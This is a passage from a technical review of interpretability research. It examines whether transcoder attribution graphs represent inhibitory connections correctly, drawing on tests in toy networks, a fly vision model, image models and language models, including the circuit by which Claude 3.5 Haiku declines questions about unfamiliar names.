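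The features matched less well when the starting year changed. The boundary between suppressed and promoted endings moves with the starting year for the neurons in the earlier study, but it hardly moves for several of the most influential transcoder features. The layer 8 feature promotes 62 even when the war started in 1790. Other features contribute only for a narrow range of starting years, such as one that contributes only from 1706 to 1714 and another only for 1711. One fairly influential feature promotes small numbers and suppresses large ones, which is the opposite of what the task requires.

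A negative edge from the layer 8 feature to the logit for "05" would therefore agree with the known behaviour on the 1711 prompt. But a researcher who concluded from this edge that the feature suppresses years before the start of the war would be wrong on a prompt about a war that started in 1790.

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and other organisations discuss this result in a joint review (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). They think the narrow features are probably a consequence of training transcoders to be sparse. They also note that, for arithmetic addition, transcoders produce lookup features for particular combinations of inputs, whereas other research found that models represent numbers on a helix. Goodfire suggests that choosing features from many prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

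The replication has two weaknesses as a test of inhibition. Goodfire calculated the effects from the features' decoder vectors without ablating or steering any feature, so it compared two descriptions of the mechanism but didn't test the new one causally. It also selected features by their effect on the ten most likely tokens, which are mostly valid answers, so it could have missed a feature that only suppressed invalid years.

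### A fly model with known inhibitory connections

Transcoders can show inhibition that the original model lacks or miss inhibition that it has, but attribution itself might also be worse at finding inhibitory connections than excitatory ones. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested this in flyvis, a neural network that models the fruit fly's visual system. Its wiring follows the fly's connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. About 38% of the model's 604 classes of connection between cell types are inhibitory.

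Dhawan intervened on each class separately in ten trained versions of the model, for two motion-detection behaviours. In the main test, Dhawan replaced the signal through a connection with its average over other stimuli and measured how much the output changed. Dhawan then compared these measurements with estimates from two attribution methods, integrated gradients and edge attribution patching, which use the network's gradients to predict the effect of each intervention. A connection counted as missed if it ranked in the top 20 by measured effect but outside the method's top 40.

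| | Integrated gradients | Edge attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| Important connections missed, out of 400 | 127 | 72 |
| Inhibitory share of those missed | 44.1% | 50.0% |
| Inhibitory share of all important connections | 43–46% | 43–46% |

The results didn't support Dhawan's prediction that the missed connections would be disproportionately inhibitory. Of the 72 connections that edge attribution patching missed, 36 were inhibitory, compared with the 31 to 33 expected from the inhibitory share of the important connections. That difference is too small to indicate a bias.

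In an earlier comparison, inhibitory connections made up 56% and 63% of the misses, which seemed to confirm the prediction. But the replacement signal was an average over the same stimulus, which leaked information about the stimulus back into the network. The attribution scores also estimated the effect of setting a connection to zero, not the effect of the intervention Dhawan measured. The excess of inhibitory connections disappeared when Dhawan averaged over other stimuli and matched the scores to the intervention.

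FlyHack applies attribution methods to the model's actual connections, without transcoders, so its result can't show whether transcoder features represent inhibition correctly. A recurrent vision model may also differ from a language model in other ways. The result does suggest that gradient-based attribution doesn't systematically miss inhibition when every connection is included. The problems with attribution graphs are more likely to come from how the graphs are built, such as leaving out inactive features.

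The lesson about matching scores to interventions should carry over more directly to attribution graphs. An edge in an attribution graph measures a source's contribution relative to an activation of zero. If researchers replace the source's activation with its average, a correct edge may predict the result badly. In the fly model, edge attribution patching scores had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the measured effects when they matched the intervention, and 0.13 with the same effects when they assumed zeroing.

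### From small networks to language models

Tests on a toy network can prove that a failure is possible and identify its cause, but they can't show how often it happens in a language model. The network built by Lange and colleagues has only 16 possible inputs, so a transcoder can easily memorise them. They acknowledge that lookup tables may be impractical for language, which would make a transcoder more likely to learn the real intermediate steps.

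Their evidence from language models is mixed. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, nearly all the positive contributions to the most likely token came from cross-layer features in the first two layers. This analysis excluded negative edges, so it doesn't show whether inhibition collapses in the same way.

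The problem appears milder in a larger model. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained a cross-layer transcoder for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base that could distribute 360 active features per token freely across layers. Layer 3 received 13.8, more than expected for a layer that is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received only 0.9. This fits the argument that early features perform computation that the model does in later layers. But the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, received the most, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16, so the computation had not all moved into the first few layers.

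Better reconstruction doesn't show which transcoder is right either. The joint review found that cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher than per-layer ones on how much of a graph runs through features instead of error nodes. The collapsed toy circuit would score very well on this measure, because it has no reconstruction error.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026) came closer to a test with a known answer on real text. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at once, which made the neurons much easier to interpret. A transcoder with the same size and sparsity reproduced one MLP's output with a normalised error of only 0.01. But the average cosine similarity between each neuron's true output vector and the closest transcoder vector was 0.71, an angle of about 45 degrees.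 An error of that size could change the sign of a weak connection, although the comparison covered only one layer, so it didn't test edges between layers.

Even with a known circuit, the choice of test matters. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a common score that measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's output after researchers replace all the signals outside it. In one small model, the paper compared the known circuit with altered ones of the same size. The score favoured the worse circuit in 72% of comparisons when the outside signals were replaced with zeros, but in only 1% when they were replaced with signals from other prompts. Large language models have no known circuit to reveal such a mistake, so researchers have to rely on how well a graph predicts the effects of interventions, including ablations of many features at once.

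## Ablation tests over many features at once

To test a whole attribution graph, researchers can ablate many features, one after another, and check whether the original model changes as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues did this for every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. The graphs predicted fairly well how strongly one feature affects another, but the tests didn't measure whether the effect was an increase or a decrease, which is what matters for an inhibitory edge.

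### Influence and the size of an effect

In one test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature and used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. A feature's influence score predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output, which in turn predicted it better than the feature's activation. KL divergence is never negative, so ablating a feature that supports the model's answer can give the same value as ablating one that opposes it.

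The researchers also tested effects between features. They ablated each feature with constrained patching and measured how the activations of downstream features changed. They divided each change by the target's original activation, took the absolute value and compared it with the source's influence on the target. The average Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 means that two rankings are in the same order and about 0 means that they are unrelated. Few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or a small influence but a large effect. This is some evidence that the original model doesn't usually cancel an ablation by activating other features, which was one of the researchers' concerns.

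Both quantities in this correlation are unsigned, so it gives no direct evidence about inhibition. The correlation would still be 0.72 if every edge in all 20 graphs had the opposite sign.

It can also make a correct graph look wrong. Take the earlier example of a feature with a threshold of zero, inputs of +6, −5 and +1, and therefore an activation of 2:

| Input removed | Influence on the target | Target's activation | Size of the change, relative to 2 |
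|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | 50% | 2 → 0 | 100% |
| −5 | 42% | 2 → 7 | 250% |
| +1 | 8% | 2 → 1 | 50% |

Removing a positive input can't lower the activation by more than 100%, but removing an inhibitor can raise it by any amount. The inhibitor therefore ranks second by influence but first by effect. The rank correlation for these three inputs is only 0.5, even though the graph describes them perfectly. Dividing by the original activation also excludes every target that was inactive before the ablation, so the test can't cover features that an inhibitor had switched off completely.

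The figure of 0.72 also combines easy and difficult predictions. Each patch covered the source feature's layer and the next two, a range that Ameisen and colleagues call arbitrary. If a target reads its input within that range, a direct edge passes the test almost automatically. Targets in later layers are more informative because the original model's MLPs have to respond in between. A separate correlation for those targets would be better evidence of whether the two models share a mechanism.

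### Comparing the two models as a whole

Ameisen and colleagues also compared how the local replacement model and the original model respond to the same perturbation. They changed the activations at one token position in both models and let the change spread. At each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activations, which left one vector for the predicted change in the replacement model and one for the real change in the original.

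They tried three kinds of perturbation: a random direction, a feature's encoder vector, and a change in an earlier feature's activation. They consider the last the most realistic. A random direction may be one the model hardly uses, and the replacement model is unusually sensitive to encoder vectors.

Unlike a standard graph, this comparison covers features that turn on when an inhibitor is removed. The local replacement model's predictions include them because it can activate features that were inactive in the original run.

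One layer after the perturbation, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Its sign reflects the overall directions of the two vectors, whereas an edge concerns a single target feature, whose encoder takes the whole vector as input.

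Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are about 37 degrees apart. If a feature's encoder pointed in a random direction, the predicted and real changes in its pre-activation would have opposite signs with a probability of 37/180, or about 20%. At a cosine similarity of 0.5, the probability would be a third. These are rough estimates for single features, since real encoders aren't random. Most sign errors would affect targets that barely respond to the change, so the result supports the signs of strong effects more than those of weak ones.

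The squared error depends on size as well as direction. If the predicted change is r times as long as the real one and their cosine similarity is c, the squared error divided by the squared length of the real change is

r² − 2rc + 1

With c = 0.8 and r = 1, this equals 0.4, so the reported figures fit a prediction of about the right size. If the prediction were twice as long as the real change, the error would be 1.8, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting no change.

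In later layers, the predicted sizes became much less accurate than the predicted directions. Ameisen and colleagues describe the errors in size as potentially catastrophic, especially for larger transcoders. The predicted directions worsened gradually, and about equally for transcoders of different sizes. Per-layer transcoders had broadly the same cosine similarities, and in the largest ones the errors built up slightly faster over several layers.

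Errors in the size of an inhibitory effect matter because features have thresholds. In the running example, "can't answer" has 3.2 of support and a threshold of 1.0. Suppose the local replacement model predicts that a familiar name contributes −1.5, which would leave 1.7 of support and keep the feature active. If the real contribution is −3.0, only 0.2 remains and the feature switches off. The prediction has the right sign but is wrong about whether the feature stays active.

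The researchers froze attention patterns in both models to isolate errors made by the transcoders. The local replacement model has fixed patterns by design, so if the original model had recomputed its own, the comparison would also have included attention changes, which the graph isn't meant to predict. However, a language model normally recomputes its attention after an ablation, so the 0.8 doesn't measure how well the local replacement model predicts the original model's behaviour in ordinary use.

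### Ablations in an unmodified image model

*DifFRACT* tests features in FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images from text. The researchers subtracted one feature's contribution from the output of one MLP and otherwise ran the model unmodified, so it recomputed attention and normalisation in response.

The tests covered 86 graphs, each of which traces the causes of one feature. In each graph, the 30 features with the most influence on other features were ablated one at a time, and the change in the pre-activations of the other 29 was measured. This gave 870 ordered pairs per graph. The Spearman correlation between influence and effect averaged 0.68 for features in the part of the model that processes the image and 0.55 for features in the part that processes the prompt. Individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. On two other image models, the averages were 0.62 and 0.58.

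These figures suggest that influence still predicts the size of effects when attention is free to change. They can't show how much freeing attention reduces accuracy, because *DifFRACT* also differs from the language-model test in its model, its transcoders and its choice of features. The 86 graphs come from the paper's case studies, so they aren't an independent sample. Pairs with similar predicted influence could also have real effects that differed by a factor of ten or more. As in the language-model test, both quantities were absolute values, so the correlations don't test whether influence predicts the sign of an effect.

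*DifFRACT* includes one experiment on an inhibitory feature, which is active on the word "dog" and has negative edges onto features for cats. The researchers suspected that this feature keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. They steered features in 12 scenes with three random seeds each, and annotators labelled the images without knowing which intervention had produced them.

| Prompt | Intervention (multiple of normal activation) | Result in 36 images |
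|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat features at −60 | Cat disappears in 32 |
| Dog | Suppressor at −60 | Cat appears in 0 |
| Dog | Dog features at −60 | Dog disappears in 29, cat appears in 1 |
| Dog | Dog features at −20 and suppressor at −30 | Dog becomes a cat in 13 |

The last row suggests that the suppressor contributes, since steering the dog features alone almost never produced a cat. But the dog features were also at a different strength in that row, and the researchers acknowledge that this prevents a clean comparison. Steering the dog features to −20 without changing the suppressor would settle the question.

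The strength of the steering is also a problem. Ablation would remove the suppressor's normal effect on the cat features. Steering it to −30 removes that effect and adds support for cats that is 30 times as large. This can show that the feature's output points away from cats, but not that its normal activity is what keeps cats from appearing.

### Matching the signs of the strongest edges

The largest test of signs on a language model comes from Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. To keep graphs readable for long conversations with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, they trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations averaged over each turn. Each graph therefore has one node per feature per turn instead of one per feature per token. For comparison, they also built graphs with an ordinary autoencoder and with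 a hybrid of the two.

To check the edges, they added a vector of length 1 along the source feature's decoder direction at every token of a turn and measured the change in the target's pre-activation. They tested the 40 highest-weighted edges between layers in each graph, for a total of 36,000 interventions across 300 conversations and three kinds of autoencoder. The sign of the change matched the sign of the edge in nearly 100% of cases on average, and in at least 95% for every graph.

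This would be strong evidence about inhibition if many of the 40 edges were negative, but Der and colleagues don't report how many were. They also don't say whether "highest-weighted" means the largest in absolute value or the most positive. If it means the most positive, the sample may contain no inhibitory edges. Even if they ranked edges by absolute value, only two of the 40 might be negative, and then guessing "positive" every time would be 95% accurate.

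The test is also close to the calculation that produced the edges. Der and colleagues compute an edge from a gradient, which measures how much the target's pre-activation responds to a very small push along the source's decoder direction. In their intervention, they push somewhat further in the same direction and measure the same pre-activation. The edges and interventions agreed less on size than on sign, and the agreement on size declined in longer conversations. This fits their explanation that more nonlinear effects, which a gradient doesn't capture, accumulate in longer conversations. They don't report whether they froze attention.

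Measuring pre-activations also leaves the threshold untested. Suppose researchers remove "familiar name" in three versions of the running example, where "can't answer" has a threshold of 1.0:

| Support from other inputs | Contribution of the name | Pre-activation of "can't answer" | Activation of "can't answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | −1.5 | 1.7 → 3.2 | 1.7 → 3.2 |
| 3.2 | −2.5 | 0.7 → 3.2 | 0 → 3.2 |
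| 0.8 | −1.5 | −0.7 → 0.8 | 0 → 0 |

The pre-activation rises in every row, so a test that checks only the sign of the change would count three successes. But in the last row, "can't answer" stays inactive and contributes nothing to the output. In the middle row it goes from inactive to strongly active, a larger change than the pre-activation shows. *DifFRACT* has the same limitation, because it also measures pre-activations.

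### Results that separate increases from decreases

*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) reports increases and decreases in logits separately. It uses an existing editing technique to change one fact in Gemma-2-2B, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and compares the attribution graphs before and after the edit. A feature that is active only after the edit may support the new answer, and one that is active only before it may support the old answer.

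They then returned to the unedited model and patched whole sets of these features to raise the new answer's logit or lower the old one's. For 24 edits, they compared each set with an equally large set chosen by influence alone. They measured logits relative to the vocabulary average:

| | Features that the edit changed | Features with the most influence |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the new answer | +9.98 | +5.90 |
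| Lowering the old answer | −42.4 | −41.3 |

These results are for the top 5% of features. Friedman and Song also measured how much features changed on prompts about other subjects with the same original answer, such as other landmarks in Paris. When they kept only features whose change exceeded nearly all the changes on those prompts, their method still raised the new answer more than influence did (+8.16 against +4.94), but influence lowered the old answer more (−35.3 against −24.8).

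The split between increases and decreases doesn't match the split between positive and negative edges. Turning down a feature that supports "Paris" lowers the logit for "Paris" through a positive edge, with no inhibition in the model. The comparison between sets of the same size is more useful. Patching many features at once often has a large effect whichever features a researcher chooses, so the effect means little without a comparison to the effect of an equally large set.

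*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models trained on gene activity in single cells, records the signs of effects on a large scale. Its main analysis lists 52,116 effects of one feature on another and labels 80.1% of them inhibitory, meaning that ablating the source lowers the target. In those cases the source had been supporting the target, so the edges would be positive in an attribution graph. Only the remaining 19.9% are suppression in the sense used for attribution graphs.

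The edges in that study are themselves the results of ablations, so they aren't predictions that an ablation could confirm. The proportion still shows how unbalanced the two signs can be. Suppose that 20% of the edges in a test are negative, and that a graph predicts the right sign for 95% of the positive edges but only 50% of the negative ones. Its overall accuracy would be 86%, even though it did no better than chance on the negative edges.

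### A signed test for attribution graphs

No published test appears to report separately how well a language model's attribution graph predicts the effects of its positive edges and its negative edges. Dhawan compared excitatory and inhibitory connections in the fly model, but did not use transcoders. Most of the parts for a signed test already exist, and mainly the predictions would need to change.

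**Signed predictions.** Influence scores can't be used because they discard signs. Researchers could instead put the signed weights between active features and logits into a matrix W and add up all the paths:

T = W + W² + W³ + …

Every edge leads to a later layer or to the output, so the sum has finitely many terms and needs no normalisation. Ablating a source s should change the summed input of a target t by −a(s) × T(s→t). In the running example, the path from "familiar name" through "can't answer" to the logit for "I" has weight −0.5 × 2.0 = −1.0. If the "familiar name" feature has activation 3.0, ablating it should raise the logit by 3.0.

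This formula fails when a feature crosses its threshold. If the name's activation is 5.0, "can't answer" is inactive and missing from the graph, so the formula predicts no change in the logit. But ablating the name would activate "can't answer" at 3.2 and raise the logit by 6.4. Researchers should run the ablation in the local replacement model with its thresholds working, and record which inactive features come on. They could then run the same ablation in the original model, encode its activations with the transcoder, and count how many predicted and unpredicted features came on.

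**Knock-on targets.** The test should score effects that pass through at least one intermediate feature, with the end of the patch chosen in advance. The most informative pairs have a direct edge and a total effect of opposite signs, because the direct edge, which passes automatically, can't produce the predicted change by itself. For example, if a source contributes +0.5 to a logit directly and −2.0 through other features, the graph predicts that ablating it will raise the logit by 1.5. If the knock-on suppression doesn't exist in the original model, the logit will fall by 0.5.

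**Matched random controls.** Removing almost any feature can shorten the residual stream, and normalisation then strengthens every other signal, even where there is no inhibitory edge. A test that lets the model recompute normalisation could therefore appear to confirm negative edges by accident.

Researchers could detect this by ablating random features and counting how often the same target rises. For groups of features, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a suitable control, which is a random set from outside the groups under study with the same number of features in each layer. For inhibition, the control features should also write vectors of similar length, since the length determines how much normalisation changes.

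Each ablation should run once with attention frozen and once with it free to change. If removing an inhibitor raises the target in both runs, the suppression is probably real and matters in the ordinary model. If the target rises only with frozen attention, a change in where the model attends cancels the effect. If it rises only with free attention, the suppression works through attention and the graph has no edge for it.

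The results should give the accuracy for positive and negative predictions separately, next to the rates for random controls. The sample size should be the number of prompts, because hundreds of pairs from one graph share the same features and aren't independent. Ablating a single feature often changes the output very little, so the test would also need to ablate groups of features.

A 20-token prompt in the 18-layer model requires about 1,760 ablations. Adding one random control for each feature and running every ablation under two attention settings would raise this to about 7,000, which is a manageable amount of computation.

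## Intervening on one suppression circuit: familiar names and the default to decline

Without a signed test of whole graphs, most of the evidence about inhibition comes from single circuits that researchers have traced and then intervened on. The best documented is the circuit behind the running example. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions by default in dialogue, and that features for familiar names and known answers suppress this default. Most of their interventions gave results consistent with the circuit, but generally required strengths well above the features' natural activations.

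### The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Whether Haiku declines depends on the format of the prompt. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continues with pickleball, a reasonable guess because such a sentence almost always ends with a sport. When a user asks the same thing in a dialogue, Haiku apologises and says it can't find a record of such a person. Developers train models not to guess when answering as an assistant, and Lindsey and colleagues wanted to find the circuit responsible for this behaviour.

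The researchers traced a graph back from the "I" that opens the apology. Sports features support the name of a sport, but "can't answer" features support "I" more strongly. The "can't answer" features get direct input from features that are active on almost any dialogue, which is why the researchers describe declining as the default. "Unknown name" features add support. Their input comes from the tokens of the name and from a general feature for first names, so they also seem to switch on whenever a name appears, unless something suppresses them.

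A model that declines by default needs some way to stop declining when it knows the answer. A graph leaves out fully suppressed features, so the researchers took the features to look for from the Batkin graph. When they asked Haiku the same question about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball", and every "can't answer" feature was inactive or less active. Features about Michael Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which had negative edges onto the "can't answer" features.

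The two questions differ only in the surname, so the dialogue format should give "can't answer" the same default input in both. Changing the name from Batkin to Jordan adds inhibition from the "known answer" features, but it may also remove support from the "unknown name" features. If, for example, 0.8 of the 3.2 of support for "can't answer" in the Batkin question comes from "unknown name", the activation of "can't answer" could fall to 2.4 for Jordan without any inhibition. The graph gives a separate number for each influence, but testing the inhibitory one requires changing the "known answer" features alone.

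### What the interventions did

| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Boost "known answer" and "known entity" | Haiku names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Inhibit "known answer" | Haiku sometimes gives an uncertain reply, such as "Hypothetical" |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Boost "known answer" | "Can't answer" and "unknown name" weaken, and Haiku makes up an answer |
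| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Inhibit "known answer" and "known entity" | "Can't answer" and "unknown name" strengthen, and Haiku eventually declines |
| Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" | Haiku doesn't decline |

In the Batkin result, Haiku named an arbitrary sport. If the boosted features had carried facts about Michael Jordan, it would probably have answered "basketball". This suggests that the boosted features affect whether Haiku answers, while other features determine what the answer is.

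The same features also matter for questions about papers. Without intervention, Haiku says it can't confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the project, and none of the "known answer" features is active. Asked about Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it names a famous paper that he didn't write. Several features from the Jordan prompt are active here, though more weakly, and they have negative edges onto "can't answer" and "unknown name". Haiku may therefore be recognising Karpathy's name and suppressing its default to decline, even though it doesn't know his papers.

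Inhibiting "known answer" on the Jordan prompt gave a weaker result. Haiku only sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". If those features were all that held back the default, it should have apologised as it did for Batkin. The question asked for a one-word answer, which may explain the form of these replies but not why they appeared only sometimes.

Activating "unknown name" on the Jordan prompt did not make Haiku decline, and there are at least two possible explanations. "Known answer" may have outweighed it. In the running example, a very familiar name leaves "can't answer" with a pre-activation of −0.3, and adding 0.8 from "unknown name" would raise this only to 0.5, below the threshold of 1.0. Alternatively, the "unknown name" features may be active on unfamiliar names but have little effect on the decision to decline. Activating "unknown name" while ablating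 "known answer" would help distinguish these explanations, because only the first predicts that Haiku would then decline much more readily than with the ablation alone.

The successful interventions also don't show how the effect reached the output. The "known answer" features could bypass "can't answer" and lower the logit for "I" or raise the logits of possible answers. The fall in "can't answer" doesn't rule this out, because a direct edge nearly always passes a steering test. A better test would boost "known answer" for Batkin while holding "can't answer" at its original activation. If Haiku still named a sport, the effect must have taken another route.

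### What very strong steering can show

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the strengths they needed were high, and conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism. Strong steering is a problem because it can make a minor inhibitor look decisive. Suppose that "familiar name" has a weight of only −0.1 onto "can't answer", instead of −0.5, and a normal activation of 3.0:

| Steering strength | Contribution to "can't answer" | Pre-activation | Activation |
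|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (normal) | −0.3 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 5× | −1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 10× | −3.0 | 0.2 | 0 |

At ten times its normal strength, the name switches "can't answer" off, and the model starts guessing. This shows that the weight is negative. But at normal strength the name cancels less than a tenth of the support for "can't answer", so if "can't answer" is inactive on a real prompt, something else must be mostly responsible.

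Strong inhibition causes a similar problem. With the original weight of −0.5, ablating "familiar name" removes a contribution of −1.5 and returns "can't answer" to 3.2. Steering "familiar name" to −4 times its normal activation contributes +6.0 and raises "can't answer" to 9.2, nearly three times its level on a prompt with no familiar name. The model might decline at 9.2 but not at 3.2. In the Karpathy experiment, Haiku declined only after substantial inhibition, so the result doesn't show that removing the suppression alone would have made it decline.

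A large added vector also weakens unrelated signals through normalisation. If the vector is perpendicular to the residual stream and twice as long, every existing signal falls to about 45% of its former strength (1/√5). The support for "can't answer" would fall from 3.2 to about 1.4 even if the added vector had nothing to do with names, and researchers testing for inhibition could mistake this drop for the effect they hope to find.

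Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, describe the extreme case. They multiplied the output h of an attention head or MLP by a factor α before adding it to the rest of the residual stream, R. When α is very large,

(R + αh) / size(R + αh) ≈ h / size(h)

When steering is this strong, the rest of the stream disappears from the expression, along with nearly everything the model had computed from the prompt. The rate of unwarranted answers was nearly the same whether the components that favour declining were amplified by 100 or by 1,000. Steering at such strengths shows what a direction does by itself, which may differ from what it does in a normal computation.

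### Earlier work with sparse autoencoders

Researchers had already found similar features in open models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for sparse autoencoder features that were active on one group but not the other in all four categories. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one such feature is active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on invented names such as "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men".

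These autoencoders were trained on the base model, before any assistant training, but the features also affected the chat version. Steering with the unknown-name feature made the smaller chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. When Ferrando and colleagues edited the model's weights so that nothing could write along that feature's direction, the model declined much less often. The weight edit is better evidence of how the model normally works because it removes a signal instead of adding a large one.

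The evidence that familiarity suppresses declining was weaker. Steering with the known-name feature lowered the rate of declining only slightly in the small Gemma model and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues also found that both kinds of feature changed how strongly later attention heads attend to the name, an effect that attribution graphs leave out.

They steered at about twice the length of the residual stream, the same ratio as in the normalisation example. In one of their tests, the result depended heavily on the steering strength. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the chat model made up a birthplace. It declined to answer at strengths from 200 to 400, but at 500 it described Barnhorst as a professional soccer player. At 700 it asked for the correct spelling of the name, and at 1,100 it produced a garbled sentence about baseball.

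Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, retested these features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They first repeated the published steering at a strength of 400, which raised the share of 400 questions the model declined from 33% to 79%. The original method of detecting declines, which searches for set phrases, would have given 92% for the same replies. They then used 400 new questions and changed the unknown-name feature only at the last token of the name:

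| Value of the unknown-name feature | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8, maximum 31.7) | 37.0% |
| 15.5 (near the 95th percentile) | 38.5% |
| 117.8 (the value under the published steering) | 49.0% |

A high but natural value had no clear effect. The value reached under the published steering, nearly four times the highest natural one, raised the rate by only 12 points. The published method raised it by 46 points, but it also steered the tokens after the name, so much of its effect probably came from steering those tokens.

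Che and Li also swapped features' natural values between the questions in each of 148 matched pairs. The model declined 27.7 percentage points more often when the name was unknown, and they used the swaps to measure how much of that difference each feature could account for.

| Feature | Value copied | Effect on declining | Share of the natural difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-name | From known to unknown | −5.4 points | 20% |
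| Known-name | From unknown to known | +1.4 points | 5% |
| Unknown-name | From unknown to known | +3.4 points | 12% |
| Unknown-name | From known to unknown | −2.0 points | 7% |

The first row approximates boosting "known answer" for Batkin at natural strength. All four effects are in the direction expected from Haiku's circuit, but none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The method can detect larger effects. When Che and Li set a separate direction for refusing instructions to its average value on refusals, the refusal rate rose by 29 points.

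A single feature may be too narrow to capture the whole signal, so Che and Li also tested the average difference between the model's activations on known and unknown names. In Gemma, replacing the value along this direction for unknown names with the value for known names removed 61% of the natural difference, so the model seems to use familiarity at that token. The reverse swap reproduced only 27%. In Llama, the first swap removed only 7%, while the reverse reproduced 89%. Later parts of a model can compensate for an edit, which may explain some of the weak effects.

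These results show that a feature can be strongly linked to familiar names, and steer the model when pushed far beyond its natural values, while having little measurable effect at those values. They don't refute the Haiku circuit, because Lindsey and colleagues steered groups of transcoder features in a different model.

### Random features as a control

A 2026 forum post, *Entity-Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B*, repeated the comparison between Jordan and Batkin with transcoders and the library by Hanna and colleagues. It used the base model, which completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 72.8% probability. For Batkin, its top answer was "golf" at 12.1%. The researcher took the 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin and added them to the Batkin prompt at various strengths:

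| Strength relative to the Jordan prompt | Probability of "basketball" for Batkin | Most likely word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | golf |
| 1× | 8.7% | golf |
| 2× | 12.5% | basketball |
| 5× | 1.6% | course |
| 10× | 0.6% | course |

Boosting worked at normal and double strength but failed at five times normal strength. The workable range varied between prompts. In an Arabic version, steering helped at normal strength but failed at double strength, and at triple strength the model's top prediction was the German word "gegen" ("against").

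The researcher then ablated the same 4,697 features on the Jordan prompt. The probability of "basketball" fell by about 30 points, to 42.3%. Ablating an equal number of random features lowered it by an average of 29.2 points. The researcher concludes that the ablation caused general disruption and didn't isolate a circuit for recognising names.

However, the random control set may have been too similar to the set of features being tested. The ablation removed 4,697 of the 5,804 features active on the Jordan prompt, or 81%. Ablating an inactive feature has no effect, so a random set that lowered the probability by 29 points must have included many active ones. If the researcher drew it entirely from the active features, the two sets would share about 3,800 features on average. The two ablations would then have similar effects whether or not a circuit for names existed. A smaller set of features,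 chosen for their strong edges, would make a better test.

Another comparison in the post is flawed because the two sets of ablated features differ in size. Ablating 106 features that were active for three known names and for none of the unknown ones lowered the probability by 1.8%, while ablating 535 random features lowered it by 7.0%. The shared features therefore had a slightly larger effect per feature.

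The post also counted 9.7 million inhibitory edges for Batkin and 6.8 million for Jordan, a ratio of 1.43. The Batkin prompt had 7,035 active features, 1.21 times as many as the Jordan prompt, and the number of possible edges grows with roughly the square of the number of features. That alone would give a ratio of about 1.47, so the higher count for Batkin isn't evidence of more suppression.

The post's results neither confirm nor refute the inhibitory link in Haiku, because its experiments differed too much from the Haiku ones. Gemma was a base model with no trained default of declining, so "known answer" features had nothing to suppress. Even Haiku guesses when the prompt isn't in dialogue format. The boosted features in Gemma probably included some for Jordan and basketball, which could make "basketball" more likely through positive edges alone. The post also used per-layer transcoders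 instead of cross-layer ones, and tested interventions on only three pairs of names.

Random controls also matter when researchers increase the strength of steering step by step. The effect often grows steadily even for random features, so this pattern is weak evidence that researchers chose the right ones. Lindsey and colleagues found that boosting "known answer" more strongly on the Batson prompt had a progressively larger effect. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) tested this pattern in multiple-choice questions, using steering at one, two and four standard deviations. The effect increased at every step in 51.8% of cases for selected features and in 46.6% for random ones. Both rates are well above the one in six expected if the three effects were in random order.

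### Other models trained to decline

The closest parallel to the Haiku result is in Gemma-4-12B, where *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) steered a familiarity direction at a single layer. Pushing it far enough towards "unfamiliar" made the model decline every question about well-known names, and pushing it the other way eliminated declines for unknown and invented names. Four automatic checks found no sign of garbled output. Without steering, the model was more likely to decline questions about well-known athletes with lower familiarity scores (a correlation of about −0.55). These results are consistent with familiarity suppressing declines, but a direction in the residual stream can't show which features suppress them.

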